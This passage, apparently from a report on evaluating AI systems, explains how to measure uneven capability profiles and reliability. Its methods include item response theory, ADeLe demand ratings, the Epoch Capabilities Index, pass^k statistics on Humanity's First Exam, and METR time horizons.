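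Pooling works well when the true rates cluster around the average, but a jagged system may have one or two rates far from it. With the same *w*, a score of 8% would become an estimate of 65%, which would hide a severe weakness. Testers should therefore publish the raw scores next to the pooled estimates and treat extreme results separately.

A family with no failures also needs care. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of approximately

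3 / *n*

A perfect score on 25 items is therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as about 12%. Testers need 300 trials without a failure to lower that limit to 1%, and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. If all 20 families had perfect scores, the 500 trials together would put the limit for that mix of work at 0.6%, but the limit for each family would still be about 12%.

### Weaknesses nobody thought to test

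These comparisons can reveal a weakness only if someone has listed the family of tasks where the model is weak. For example, before February 2026, few testers would have thought to ask a model whether to walk to a car wash.

The most direct way to find an unlisted weakness is to draw tasks at random from real work and check the results. If a system completes 300 random tasks without a failure, its failure rate on that work is probably below 1%, whatever types of task it fails on. But the sample can miss a rare type of task. A type that makes up 0.5% of the work has a 22% chance of not appearing among the 300.

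Testers can estimate how much of the work their sample missed with the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method that uses the kinds of task that appear exactly once. If a sample of 500 tasks contains 15 of these, then about 15/500, or 3%, of the work probably belongs to kinds that the sample missed. The estimate depends on how finely the testers divide tasks into kinds, and it doesn't indicate whether the system would fail at the missing ones.

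Sorting failures by what they have in common can suggest a new family. Any collection of mistakes will contain some apparent pattern, so testers should write new items that fit the pattern and run them before drawing a conclusion. They can also combine features systematically, as Li and colleagues did with misleading cues and hidden requirements.

Weak families can also go unnoticed inside existing tests. Cacioli's 98 learning items, which ask models to generalise about invented words, include six deliberately misleading ones. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong and chose to keep and bet on every answer. A model could fail all six and still score 94% on the learning test. Six items are too few for a precise estimate, since a model with no correct answers could have a true success rate as high as 39%, but these failures justify writing many more items of the same kind.

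Psychology offers many more ideas for what to test. The taxonomy in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* lists dozens of narrower abilities that few AI benchmarks cover, such as remembering to do something when a particular cue appears and discarding information that is out of date. Wu and colleagues have made existing experiments easier to reuse with software that converts them into a standard format for both people and models. Converting an experiment takes about an hour on average, including a researcher's checks. Psychologists designed these experiments to learn about people, so the collection is less likely to consist of tasks chosen because AI fails at them.

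A list of human abilities will still miss some weaknesses that people don't have. For example, language models have trouble with spelling partly because they process text as tokens rather than individual letters, and nobody would have thought to test for that trouble from studying human readers. Deliberately trying to break a system, using people or other models, is a better way to find such weaknesses. Testing the system on a random sample of real work can then show how often they matter.

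## Inferring abilities from item-level results

System A answered 8 of the 100 stock-keeping questions correctly, but only the item-level results show which eight. If those questions had the shortest lists, with only one or two deliveries each, then the system can keep count briefly but loses track as a list grows, and the wholesaler might try it on short lists. If the correct answers came from short and long lists alike, no kind of list would look promising.

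*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* compares measuring an AI system's ability to measuring a high jumper's. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres helps predict her next jump more than knowing that she has cleared 85% of her attempts, because the percentage depends on how high the bar was. To measure an AI system's ability this way, testers need to know how demanding each test item is and how the system's performance changes as the demand rises.

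### Ability and difficulty on one scale

*Item response theory*, which psychologists use to analyse exams, places test-takers and items on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer depends on the distance between a test-taker's ability *θ* and an item's difficulty *b*:

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The slope *a* determines how quickly the chance of a correct answer falls as items get harder. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The table shows the chances for a system with an ability of 1 on three items with a slope of 1.5.

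| Item difficulty | Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 95% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −2 | 5% |

In practice the abilities are unknown, so statisticians estimate them by finding the values that make the observed answers most probable. These estimates can be compared even when systems took different tests. If one system gets half the items right on a test of difficulty 0 and another gets half right on a test of difficulty 2, both score 50%, but their estimated abilities are 0 and 2.

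Item results can also show that a single ability is not enough to explain a system's performance. Suppose two systems each get two of the three items right, but one misses the hardest item and the other misses the easiest. Because the slopes are equal, the formula gives both systems the same ability, but missing only the easiest item is about 400 times less probable than missing only the hardest. One such result could be a fluke. If a system keeps failing easy items and passing hard ones, the easy items probably require another ability that it lacks.

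The formula extends to several abilities by adding them up:

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ − *d*)))

Here *d* is the item's overall difficulty. This version is fully compensatory. If a system's arithmetic exceeds what a stock question needs by 3 and its memory falls short by 3, the two cancel out, leaving a 50% chance of a correct answer. A non-compensatory version multiplies the separate chances for each ability, which gives 95% × 5%, or about 5%. The second result is more plausible for stock-keeping, because skill at addition can't recover a delivery the system has forgotten.

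Ordinary item response theory estimates difficulty from the test-takers' results. If every AI system fails the stock questions, they will appear extremely difficult, even though clerks find them easy. The difficulty of a new question is also unknown until several systems have tried it.

### Rating what each item demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) avoid both problems in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by rating the items in advance. Their March 2025 preprint describes tests of 15 language models on 16,108 text items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Nature published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

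The method, called ADeLe, has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two describe features that can make any item harder. *Atypicality* is how unlikely it is that a similar item has appeared online or in textbooks, where a model could have memorised the answer. *Volume* reflects how long a competent person would need to complete the item. For example, ten easy additions in one exercise are harder to get entirely right than a single addition, but they don't require better arithmetic.

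Each scale runs from 0, for items that don't need the ability, to 5 or more. Written instructions describe every level and give three examples of each. In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting that Sally will look in the basket might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The researchers had GPT-4o apply the instructions to every item, which produced 289,944 ratings. They also recorded the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

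To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues group the items by their level on that scale. At each level, they drop any item with a higher level on another scale, because the model could fail it for a different reason. They then fit a logistic curve to the success rates. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. It answered 62% of the roughly 3,800 relevant items correctly. If the test contained 500 copies of each level-5 item, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, so its ability would still be 4.3. This stability is the main advantage over a benchmark total, which changes whenever someone adds harder questions.

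The profiles show that knowledge depends mostly on model size. Models that reason at length before answering were better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. The result for understanding other minds is tentative because only about 300 items tested that ability.

The ratings also help explain why researchers disagree about whether models can reason. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the study, notes that the same model can score above 90% on one test labelled "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the second demands much more. Other benchmarks test abilities their names don't suggest. A civil service examination that supposedly measures logical reasoning also requires considerable knowledge and reading comprehension, so a low score doesn't necessarily indicate poor logic.

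### Predicting success on new items

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a *random forest* to predict success from an item's 18 ratings and how hard it was to guess. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. They compared it with two alternatives based on the question's wording. One is a random forest that uses word embeddings, which represent word meanings as numbers. The other is a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success.

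The main measure of accuracy is AUROC, the probability that the program gave a randomly chosen item the model solved a higher chance of being solved than a randomly chosen item it failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows averages across the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
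|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Items from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings do no better than the fine-tuned model, but once the ratings exist, training takes four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. The ratings have a small advantage on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers held out entire benchmarks, the ratings' AUROC fell to 0.75, and they report that both alternatives dropped drastically. A model's average accuracy can't predict which items it will get right, because it gives every item the same chance and therefore has an AUROC of 0.5.

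At an AUROC of 0.75, the program still ranks one pair in four in the wrong order. The fall was also largest for reasoning models, at 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others, so prediction was least reliable for the type of model that has since become standard. Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to gaps in their set of items, including a shortage of very difficult ones.

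Microsoft says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure is probably AUROC rather than the share of correct forecasts, since the preprint's AUROC values for these models are 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks and 0.85 and 0.84 on unfamiliar ones. Predicting that GPT-4o would solve every item would have been correct 71% of the time.

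Probabilities also need to be *calibrated*, meaning that a model should succeed on about 70% of the items with a predicted chance of 70%. The average error was about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 on unfamiliar tasks and 4 on unfamiliar benchmarks. This makes the method more useful for estimating how many jobs in a batch will succeed than for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

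### Measurement layouts and cooperation

*Measurement layouts* are designed to both predict and explain failures, whereas a random forest can predict a failure without explaining it. A layout is a network of formulas that links an item's demands and a system's abilities to the system's result on that item. Researchers choose the formulas based on what they know about the task. They can run the network backwards to infer abilities from results, or forwards to predict results on new items. The method is Bayesian, so it estimates each ability as a range of plausible values that narrows as evidence accumulates.

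*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied this to the Melting Pot contest, which tests whether AI agents can cooperate. The contest places the agents in simulated worlds with other, pre-programmed agents. Twenty-three teams took part, and the final round used 51 scenarios they had not seen. Each team's score was the average reward its agents collected.

High rewards don't always require cooperation. In a hypothetical contest, 70% of the scenarios reward agents that act alone and 30% require them to cooperate. Team X averages 0.9 in the solo scenarios and 0.3 in the cooperative ones, while Team Y averages 0.6 and 0.7. Team X wins overall, 0.72 to 0.63, although its agents are much worse at cooperating. A measurement layout can detect this because it takes into account which scenarios require cooperation.

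The real contest seems to have had a similar problem. Some low-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities than higher-scoring ones, and the top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that didn't require cooperation. The contest's organisers had reported that the winner used fixed rules written for particular environments. Tešić and colleagues conclude that at least one leading team may have optimised for conditions where cooperation didn't matter.

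They report that the layouts predicted results well within Melting Pot, but this doesn't show that the same abilities would predict cooperation with people. They also recommend better ratings for future contests, because some demands overlapped and others appeared in too few scenarios.

### Profiles for workplace tasks

The August 2026 workplace study combines demand ratings with a measurement layout. Its researchers started with 18 abilities and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate almost 20,000 items from 22 benchmarks. They dropped two abilities because the two models' ratings barely agreed, and merged the other 16 into eight because items that needed one often needed another:

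- information integration and control
- language
- semantic memory
- episodic memory (memory for events)
- action planning and simulation
- instrumental reasoning
- social cognition
- object permanence

The layout compares each of these abilities with the item's demand. The difference is a margin, *m*, which is positive when the system has more than enough of the ability. A *soft minimum* combines the margins of the *K* abilities that the item needs:

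*z* = *α* − (1/*τ*) log((e^(−*τm*₁) + … + e^(−*τm*ₖ)) / *K*)

A logistic function turns *z* into a chance of success. The constant *α* sets the overall level, and *τ* determines how strongly the weakest ability limits the result. The table shows the formula's results for the earlier stock question. Arithmetic has a margin of 3, memory has a margin of −3, and *α* is 0.

| Rule | *z* | Chance of success |
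|---|---|---|
| Average of the margins (*τ* close to 0) | 0 | 50% |
| Soft minimum (*τ* = 1) | −2.3 | 9% |
| Lowest margin (*τ* very large) | −3 | 5% |

The researchers chose *τ* = 1 by simulating 20 artificial agents with known abilities and checking how well the method recovered them. With this value, the correlation between true and estimated values was at least 0.76 for every ability. But they used the same formula to generate and analyse the simulated results, so this test can't show that real systems combine their abilities as the formula assumes. The study leaves that question to future work.

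The six systems in the study, from Google and OpenAI, had broadly similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses, but the gaps between them were larger for some abilities than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for action planning, while the next-best system scored 2.37. The leading systems were considerably better than the others at planning and combining information, but had only slightly more knowledge.

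The systems' profiles may have a similar shape partly because of the rating scales. The researchers don't assume that level 3 for object permanence is as hard as level 3 for semantic memory. If the object permanence scale rates difficult items too low, every system will look weak at object permanence. This problem affects comparisons between abilities within a system, but not comparisons between systems on one ability. Testing people on the same items would show whether the low scores are weaknesses by human standards.

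To connect the profiles to jobs, the researchers surveyed 410 employees in six occupational areas. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most. A system's *suitability* for an activity is the geometric mean of its ability scores, weighted by these points. Planning was among the most heavily weighted abilities for nearly every activity, but action planning was among the weakest abilities in the profiles.

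The study doesn't validate these scores against the systems' performance in real jobs. A suitability score isn't a probability of success, and it doesn't show whether a system meets a job's minimum requirements. The researchers recommend using the scores to choose which tasks to pilot, much as an employer might use an aptitude test to decide whom to interview.

### Whether one number is enough

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together across models, so a sceptic could argue that 8 or 18 abilities are needless detail. The best evidence for this view is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which according to Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula at its core:

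predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

This is item response theory with whole benchmarks in place of items. *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The fit is good, and the index's median correlation with the benchmarks in Epoch's comparison is 0.90, although this is partly because those benchmarks help determine the index.

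Epoch AI also looked for further dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that account for the most variation. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and every benchmark that contributed much to it had a positive weight. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. The remaining components looked like noise.

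Half of the variance is similar to the share a general factor explains in people, and much less than the 90% Krakauer found with five benchmarks. Most models have scores on only some of the tests, so Epoch estimated each missing score from those of the five most similar models. This may have made the results look more uniform than they are. Some of the unexplained half is probably measurement error. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models in *AI Cartography* and warn that leaderboard averages contain substantial noise.

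Benchmark scores can correlate perfectly even when every model shares a weakness, as in the earlier example of contract and stock scores. The table shows how Epoch's formula represents such a weakness for three hypothetical models on two benchmarks that each have a slope of 1.

| Model's capability | Benchmark with difficulty 0 | Benchmark with difficulty 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.8% |
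| 3 | 95% | 4.7% |

The formula accounts for the shared weakness by giving the second benchmark a high difficulty. An untested task has no difficulty estimate, so a buyer can't use a model's index to predict whether the model will score 95% or 5% on it.

Under this formula, whoever has the higher capability, person or model, should score higher on every benchmark. People read analog clocks far better than the best model, so they would have to be more capable than any model. But the best model beat human experts on graduate-level science questions, so it would have to be more capable than the experts. No single scale can fit both results if science experts read clocks about as well as other people do.

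The ADeLe Team, which published the Nature study, makes the same point about factor analysis in general. The method won't find an ability that nearly every model lacks, because that ability doesn't explain any differences between them. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so that ability contributes nothing to the difference between them. But the team goes too far in calling it inconsistent to believe that models have only one to three underlying abilities and also that they are jagged. A single factor can describe how models differ from one another even if they all share a profile that is very uneven by human standards.

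The reply shows only that shared weaknesses are compatible with a strong general factor. Finding out whether they exist requires tests that compare models with people. Clock reading is one shared weakness, and learning from experience may be another. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that AI systems struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it.

The sceptic is also partly right about the number of abilities. The ADeLe Team says that several scales predict success substantially better than one, but Zhou and colleagues found that six of their scales predicted it nearly as well as all of them. The other scales may still help to explain a failure.

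Epoch considers two explanations for the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on all tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on many of them at once. Both would produce similar benchmark results, though Epoch considers the pattern of Claude's strengths slight evidence for the contingent explanation. The difference matters to a company with an unusual task, because in the contingent world the next model may not improve at that task even if it improves at everything the developer worked on.

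Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 is better at mathematics than its overall level suggests. Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks for the cybersecurity index because the general index had almost none on that subject. Epoch scales the mathematics and software indices to rise at the same pace as the general one, so they can't show whether one field is advancing faster than another.

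### How far to trust the ratings

Demand ratings avoid the circularity of estimating difficulty from the models' own results, but they depend on a language model's judgement. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with the consensus of five people on a sample of items and found correlations of 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models studied, and its successes were the easiest to predict. That may be a coincidence, since the AUROC for Llama-3.1-405B was almost as high.

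The workplace study argues that rating questions by following written instructions is a different task from answering them, so a model can rate questions it would get wrong. This is reasonable when the difficulty is visible in the question, but less convincing when the model has to notice something the question leaves unstated. For example, a model that fails to see why the car has to be at the car wash may also rate that question as trivial.

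In the workplace study, the correlation between the two models' ratings also varied widely, from 0.38 to 0.81 for the abilities that the researchers kept. They dropped two others, including attention and inhibitory control, which covers ignoring a tempting but irrelevant detail. Models may get the car-wash question wrong because they fail to ignore such a detail, so the resulting profiles could miss this weakness.

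When items' demands are correlated, it is hard to identify the cause of a failure. If every item that needs advanced planning also needs a good memory, a system with a poor memory will fail them all and appear bad at both. The method in the Nature study doesn't fully prevent this, because it removes items with a higher demand on another scale but keeps those with an equal one. Merging abilities, as the workplace study did, makes the estimates more stable but hides which of the merged abilities is weak. Even after merging, every item in that study required language, and 97% required it at level 1 or 2. A better solution is to write items that demand a lot of one ability and very little of the others.

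Concepts from human psychology may also fit machines badly. Zhou and colleagues left out working memory and processing speed as uninformative for AI, but their other scales still reflect what people find demanding. Counting the letters in a word would get a low rating for quantitative reasoning, yet language models have often failed at it because of how they receive text.

An ability curve can't represent a system that succeeds at low and high levels of demand but fails in between, because it assumes that success declines steadily as demand rises. Tešić and colleagues consider such a system unrealistic, but jagged systems may behave this way. The models in CogBattery repeated nine digits forwards more reliably than three digits backwards, though most people would find three backwards easier.

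Testers can use mismatches between predicted and actual results to find new weaknesses. If a profile predicts a 95% chance of success and the system fails, the item may require something that none of the scales measure. Testers can expect about one failure in every 20 such items, so only a recurring pattern is worth following up.

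## Stability across repeated runs, reworded tasks and time

When Opper AI put the car-wash question to 53 models, 11 answered correctly on a single attempt, but only five did so on every run. Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Testers can measure this variation by running each task several times, but whether the score reflects it depends on how they combine the runs.

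### Two ways to count repeated attempts

*pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. Suppose testers run a task *n* times and *c* of the runs succeed. They can estimate both by asking what would happen if they picked *k* of those runs at random:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

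Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, which is zero when *n* is less than *k*. If six of eight runs succeed and *k* = 4, there are 70 possible groups of four runs. Only two runs failed, so every group includes at least one success, and pass@4 is 100%. In 15 of the 70 groups, all four runs succeeded, so pass^4 is 21%.

Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power, which here gives 0.75⁴, or 32%, overestimates pass^4 on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the result by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. Even the correct formula gives only a rough estimate for a single task. Six successes in eight runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 35% to 97%, which means a pass^4 from about 1.5% to 88%. Testers therefore average the estimates over many tasks.

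A programmer whose test suite rejects faulty code can let a model try four times and keep whichever version works, so pass@4 is the right measure. A company that sends invoices without checking them needs every one to be correct, which is closer to what pass^k measures. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024.

The two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose two systems both average 90% on single attempts. The consistent one always solves the same 90% of tasks, while the erratic one has a 90% chance of solving each task.

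| | Single attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent system | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Erratic system | 90% | 99.99% | 66% | 12% |

Taking the majority answer of three runs would raise the erratic system's accuracy to 97%, and five runs would raise it to 99%. Voting would not help the consistent system, because it fails the same tasks every time.

Most real systems are a mixture. Two runs per task are enough to estimate how much of each they contain. If *a* is the accuracy on single attempts, then

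stable share = (pass^2 − *a*²) / (*a* − *a*²)

This is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than chance differences between runs of the same task. The consistent system scores 1 and the erratic system scores 0. A system with 90% accuracy and a pass^2 of 87% scores 0.67.

### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released a benchmark of easy questions that models must answer correctly repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Each prompt is a single question with a short answer, and the models had no tools, so the scores reflect the models and not software built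 around them.

Each of the 136 prompt families has a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the testers sampled six answers to every prompt. The main measure, *family pass^4*, is the probability that all 16 answers are correct when each of a family's four prompts is attempted four times.

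With six samples per prompt, the earlier formula gives C(*c*, 4) / 15 for each prompt, and multiplying the four results gives an estimate for the family. A model that gets all 24 answers right scores 100%. One wrong answer reduces the family's score to 5/15, or 33%, and a second wrong answer to the same prompt reduces it to 7%. The published scores are consistent with this kind of calculation. The best score, 92.4%, falls between the scores for 125 of 136 families (91.9%) and 126 (92.6%), so some families must have received partial credit.

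The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2, outside the top five, scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. All of the top five scored 100% on family pass@4, which gives credit for solving a family at least once.

Some fall in the score is inevitable when 16 answers must all be right, so a fall from 98% to 92% doesn't necessarily mean erratic behaviour. The table shows what Astra's family score would have been under three different patterns of error, given its single-attempt score of 97.8%.

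| Pattern of errors | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|
| Every answer fails independently | 70% |
| The same prompts always fail, scattered at random among families | 91% |
| The same families always fail completely | 98% |
| Actual result | 92% |

Astra and the rest of the top five scored far higher than they would have if their errors were independent, which would put the other four between 52% and 72%. Their errors are concentrated in a small part of the test, but the totals don't show whether those errors are predictable. Astra would score about 91% if it always failed 12 prompts from 12 different families, and about 93% if it got 70% of answers right throughout ten families and never erred elsewhere. In the first case, a user could avoid the tasks it fails. In the second, the user would see it succeed most of the time and might come to trust it. The number of correct answers to each prompt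 would distinguish the two cases.

Faisal reports that people averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than any of the top five models. If a person's errors were independent, they would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. But people's errors may cluster as the models' do, so the true rate could be much higher. Measuring it would require people to answer whole families repeatedly.

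### Missing ability or unreliable ability

About 73% of the models' wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam concerned visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects another 23%. These percentages depend partly on how many prompts have images. But Kelly and colleagues also found that letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text and symbols, which suggests that many of these mistakes happen when the model reads the image.

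A low pass^k can mean that an ability is missing or merely unreliable, and comparing it with pass@k helps show which. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, the models' average pass@3 for counting was 16.0%. Their average pass^3 could be no higher, since pass^3 can't exceed pass@3. Every model failed on the same 61.8% of the counting items, and more attempts would rarely help with such items. The leading models on Humanity's First Exam, by contrast, nearly always found the right answer in at least one attempt but sometimes missed it in others.

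In *HumanSightBench*, models improved overall, but unevenly across abilities. The best model reached 50.0% on visual reasoning and 45.3% on recognising text. Some models did worse on particular abilities than models with lower overall scores. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored lower than Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception. Stability tests, like accuracy tests, therefore need to report results separately for each task family.

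### Choosing prompts that models fail

The designers of Humanity's First Exam looked for questions that models get wrong, so its scores are not everyday failure rates. They identified 23 narrow skills from mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new seed prompts for each. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. It also had to be easy to explain, easy for people to solve, and surprising when a model got it wrong. The final version leaves out three of the original skills.

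This selection makes failures more common than they would be in a random sample of easy questions. But the filter is fairly loose, because five models made four attempts each, giving every question 20 chances to produce an error. Even if every model had only a 1% chance of failing a question on each attempt, the question would have an 18% chance of qualifying. Some prompts may therefore have been included because of a single unlucky answer and be easy for later models.

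The panel could also affect the ranking. It contained two Gemini models, two Claude models and GPT-5.5. If newer models inherit some of their predecessors' weaknesses, questions that Gemini and Claude often failed would be harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's. OpenAI's models ranked first and second on single attempts, and this bias may have helped them. Kelly and colleagues could check this by comparing results on the questions that each panel model had failed.

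Selection matters less when we compare scores for the same model on the same prompts. The gap between Astra's 97.8% and its 92.4% is real for these questions, even if both scores would be higher on ordinary ones. The benchmark will remain selective as it grows, because Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. It also reports that leading models had improved significantly on the benchmark over the previous six months.

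### When repeating the run is not enough

Developers can remove most of the randomness from a model's answers by setting its *temperature* to zero, which makes it always choose the most probable next word. The model would then seem very stable across repeated runs, even if a small change to the prompt altered many of its answers.

*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) measured the effects of repeating runs and changing the prompt on three models that used tools. At temperature zero, repeated runs changed the result of 0.7% to 2.7% of tasks. The spread between matched runs was 0.28 to 1.1 percentage points when the prompt stayed the same, and about 11 to 58 times as large when the testers changed it. Accuracy under each version of the prompt stayed within a narrow range, presumably because newly failed tasks offset newly passed ones.

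The audit therefore recommends that testers run a small check of repeated runs at temperature zero, then spend their budget on different prompts, more tasks and checks of the marking. It also recommends that leaderboards report how sensitive their results are to the prompt. If rewording the prompt can shift results by more than the gap between two models, their order could be different for a customer who writes prompts differently.

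Repetition can still be useful in other settings. Two of the three models were older Llama models, and many products run at higher temperatures, where the same prompt can give different answers. Testers should use the settings their customers will use, and vary the wording whatever the temperature.

### Changing the problem

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) made tests that alter existing problems prominent. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Models' scores varied between versions and generally fell when only the numbers changed. Adding a sentence that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer reduced accuracy by as much as 65%. The models tested are now long out of date, but the method is still useful because it produces new questions with known answers.

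*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The accuracy of six models fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points overall and 19.8 points in law and ethics. The paper interprets this fall as evidence that models partly rely on familiar phrasing. It also classifies 13.8% of MMLU questions as contaminated, meaning they had probably appeared in training data.

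Memorisation is a plausible explanation when a model does worse on a reworded question, but the new version may also be harder or have a slightly different meaning. This is a particular risk in law, where an answer can depend on a single word. Testers can check for this by giving both versions to people who have seen neither. If people do equally well on both and models don't, the models' difficulty is probably with the wording.

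The average fall also understates how many answers changed. A 7-point drop could mean that 7% of questions went from right to wrong, or that 12% did and 5% went from wrong to right. In the second case, 17% of the results would depend on the wording. A table of changes in both directions would show this, and so would pass^k if each attempt used a different wording of the question.

Rewording a task tests whether the answer stays the same when it should. A system that always gave the same answer would pass, so testers also need changes to the task that change the correct answer. *VisualFLIP* (2026) does this with pairs of images that differ in one decisive detail. It tested 24 models and asked about each image separately, so a model couldn't compare the two.

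One of its measures, pair accuracy, is the share of image pairs for which a model answers correctly on both images. The other is how often a model repeats its answer even though the decisive evidence has changed. This second measure adjusts for a model's competence, because a weak model may repeat an answer by getting both images wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5.5 all scored above 78% on pair accuracy and below 8% on the second measure.

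The two measures sometimes ranked models differently. Among models with public weights, MiMo-v2.5 had the highest pair accuracy, but Kimi K2.6 was the least likely to wrongly repeat an answer. Models repeated their answers more often when the change was to an object's properties or position. *VisualFLIP* also found that small models with tools for manipulating images didn't necessarily respond better to the altered detail. For a warehouse that checks parcels from photographs, failing to notice a change may be the more serious fault, because most parcels are fine and a system that approved every parcel would usually be right.

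### Longer tasks at two success rates

Stability also tends to matter more in longer tasks, because there are more chances to fail. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measures how the success rate changes with the time a skilled person would need for the same task. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it has an estimated 50% chance of success, and its *80% time horizon* is the length at which that chance is 80%.

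METR fits a logistic curve, as in item response theory, with the logarithm of the task's length in place of difficulty:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person would need, *H* is the 50% horizon and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% gives

80% horizon = *H* / 2^(1.39/*β*)

Two hypothetical models with the same 50% horizon of ten hours can therefore have quite different horizons at higher success rates.

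| Success rate | *β* = 0.6 | *β* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours | 54 minutes |
| 95% | 20 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes | 13 seconds |

The bottom rows depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, so they should not be taken as a forecast, but they illustrate why it is risky to treat "ten hours" as a safe length of work.

METR's estimates from late 2025 show that models can rank differently on their 50% and 80% horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longer 50% horizon, at 4 hours 49 minutes compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But Claude Opus 4.5 had a slightly shorter 80% horizon, at 27 minutes compared with 32. Its longer 50% horizon was therefore no reason to prefer it for a job that had to be done right four times in five.

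The 50% horizon has since grown beyond what METR can measure well. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May, and described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The 80% horizon is shorter, so METR should be able to measure it with those tasks for longer.

Neither horizon directly measures consistency. A model that succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks might complete the same four out of five in every run, or it might have an 80% chance on each task. Its pass^4 at that length would be 80% in the first case and 41% in the second. A wide gap between the two horizons means that success falls slowly as tasks get longer. This can happen even if the model performs the same way in every run, because tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty for the model.

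### Whether the shape of a profile persists

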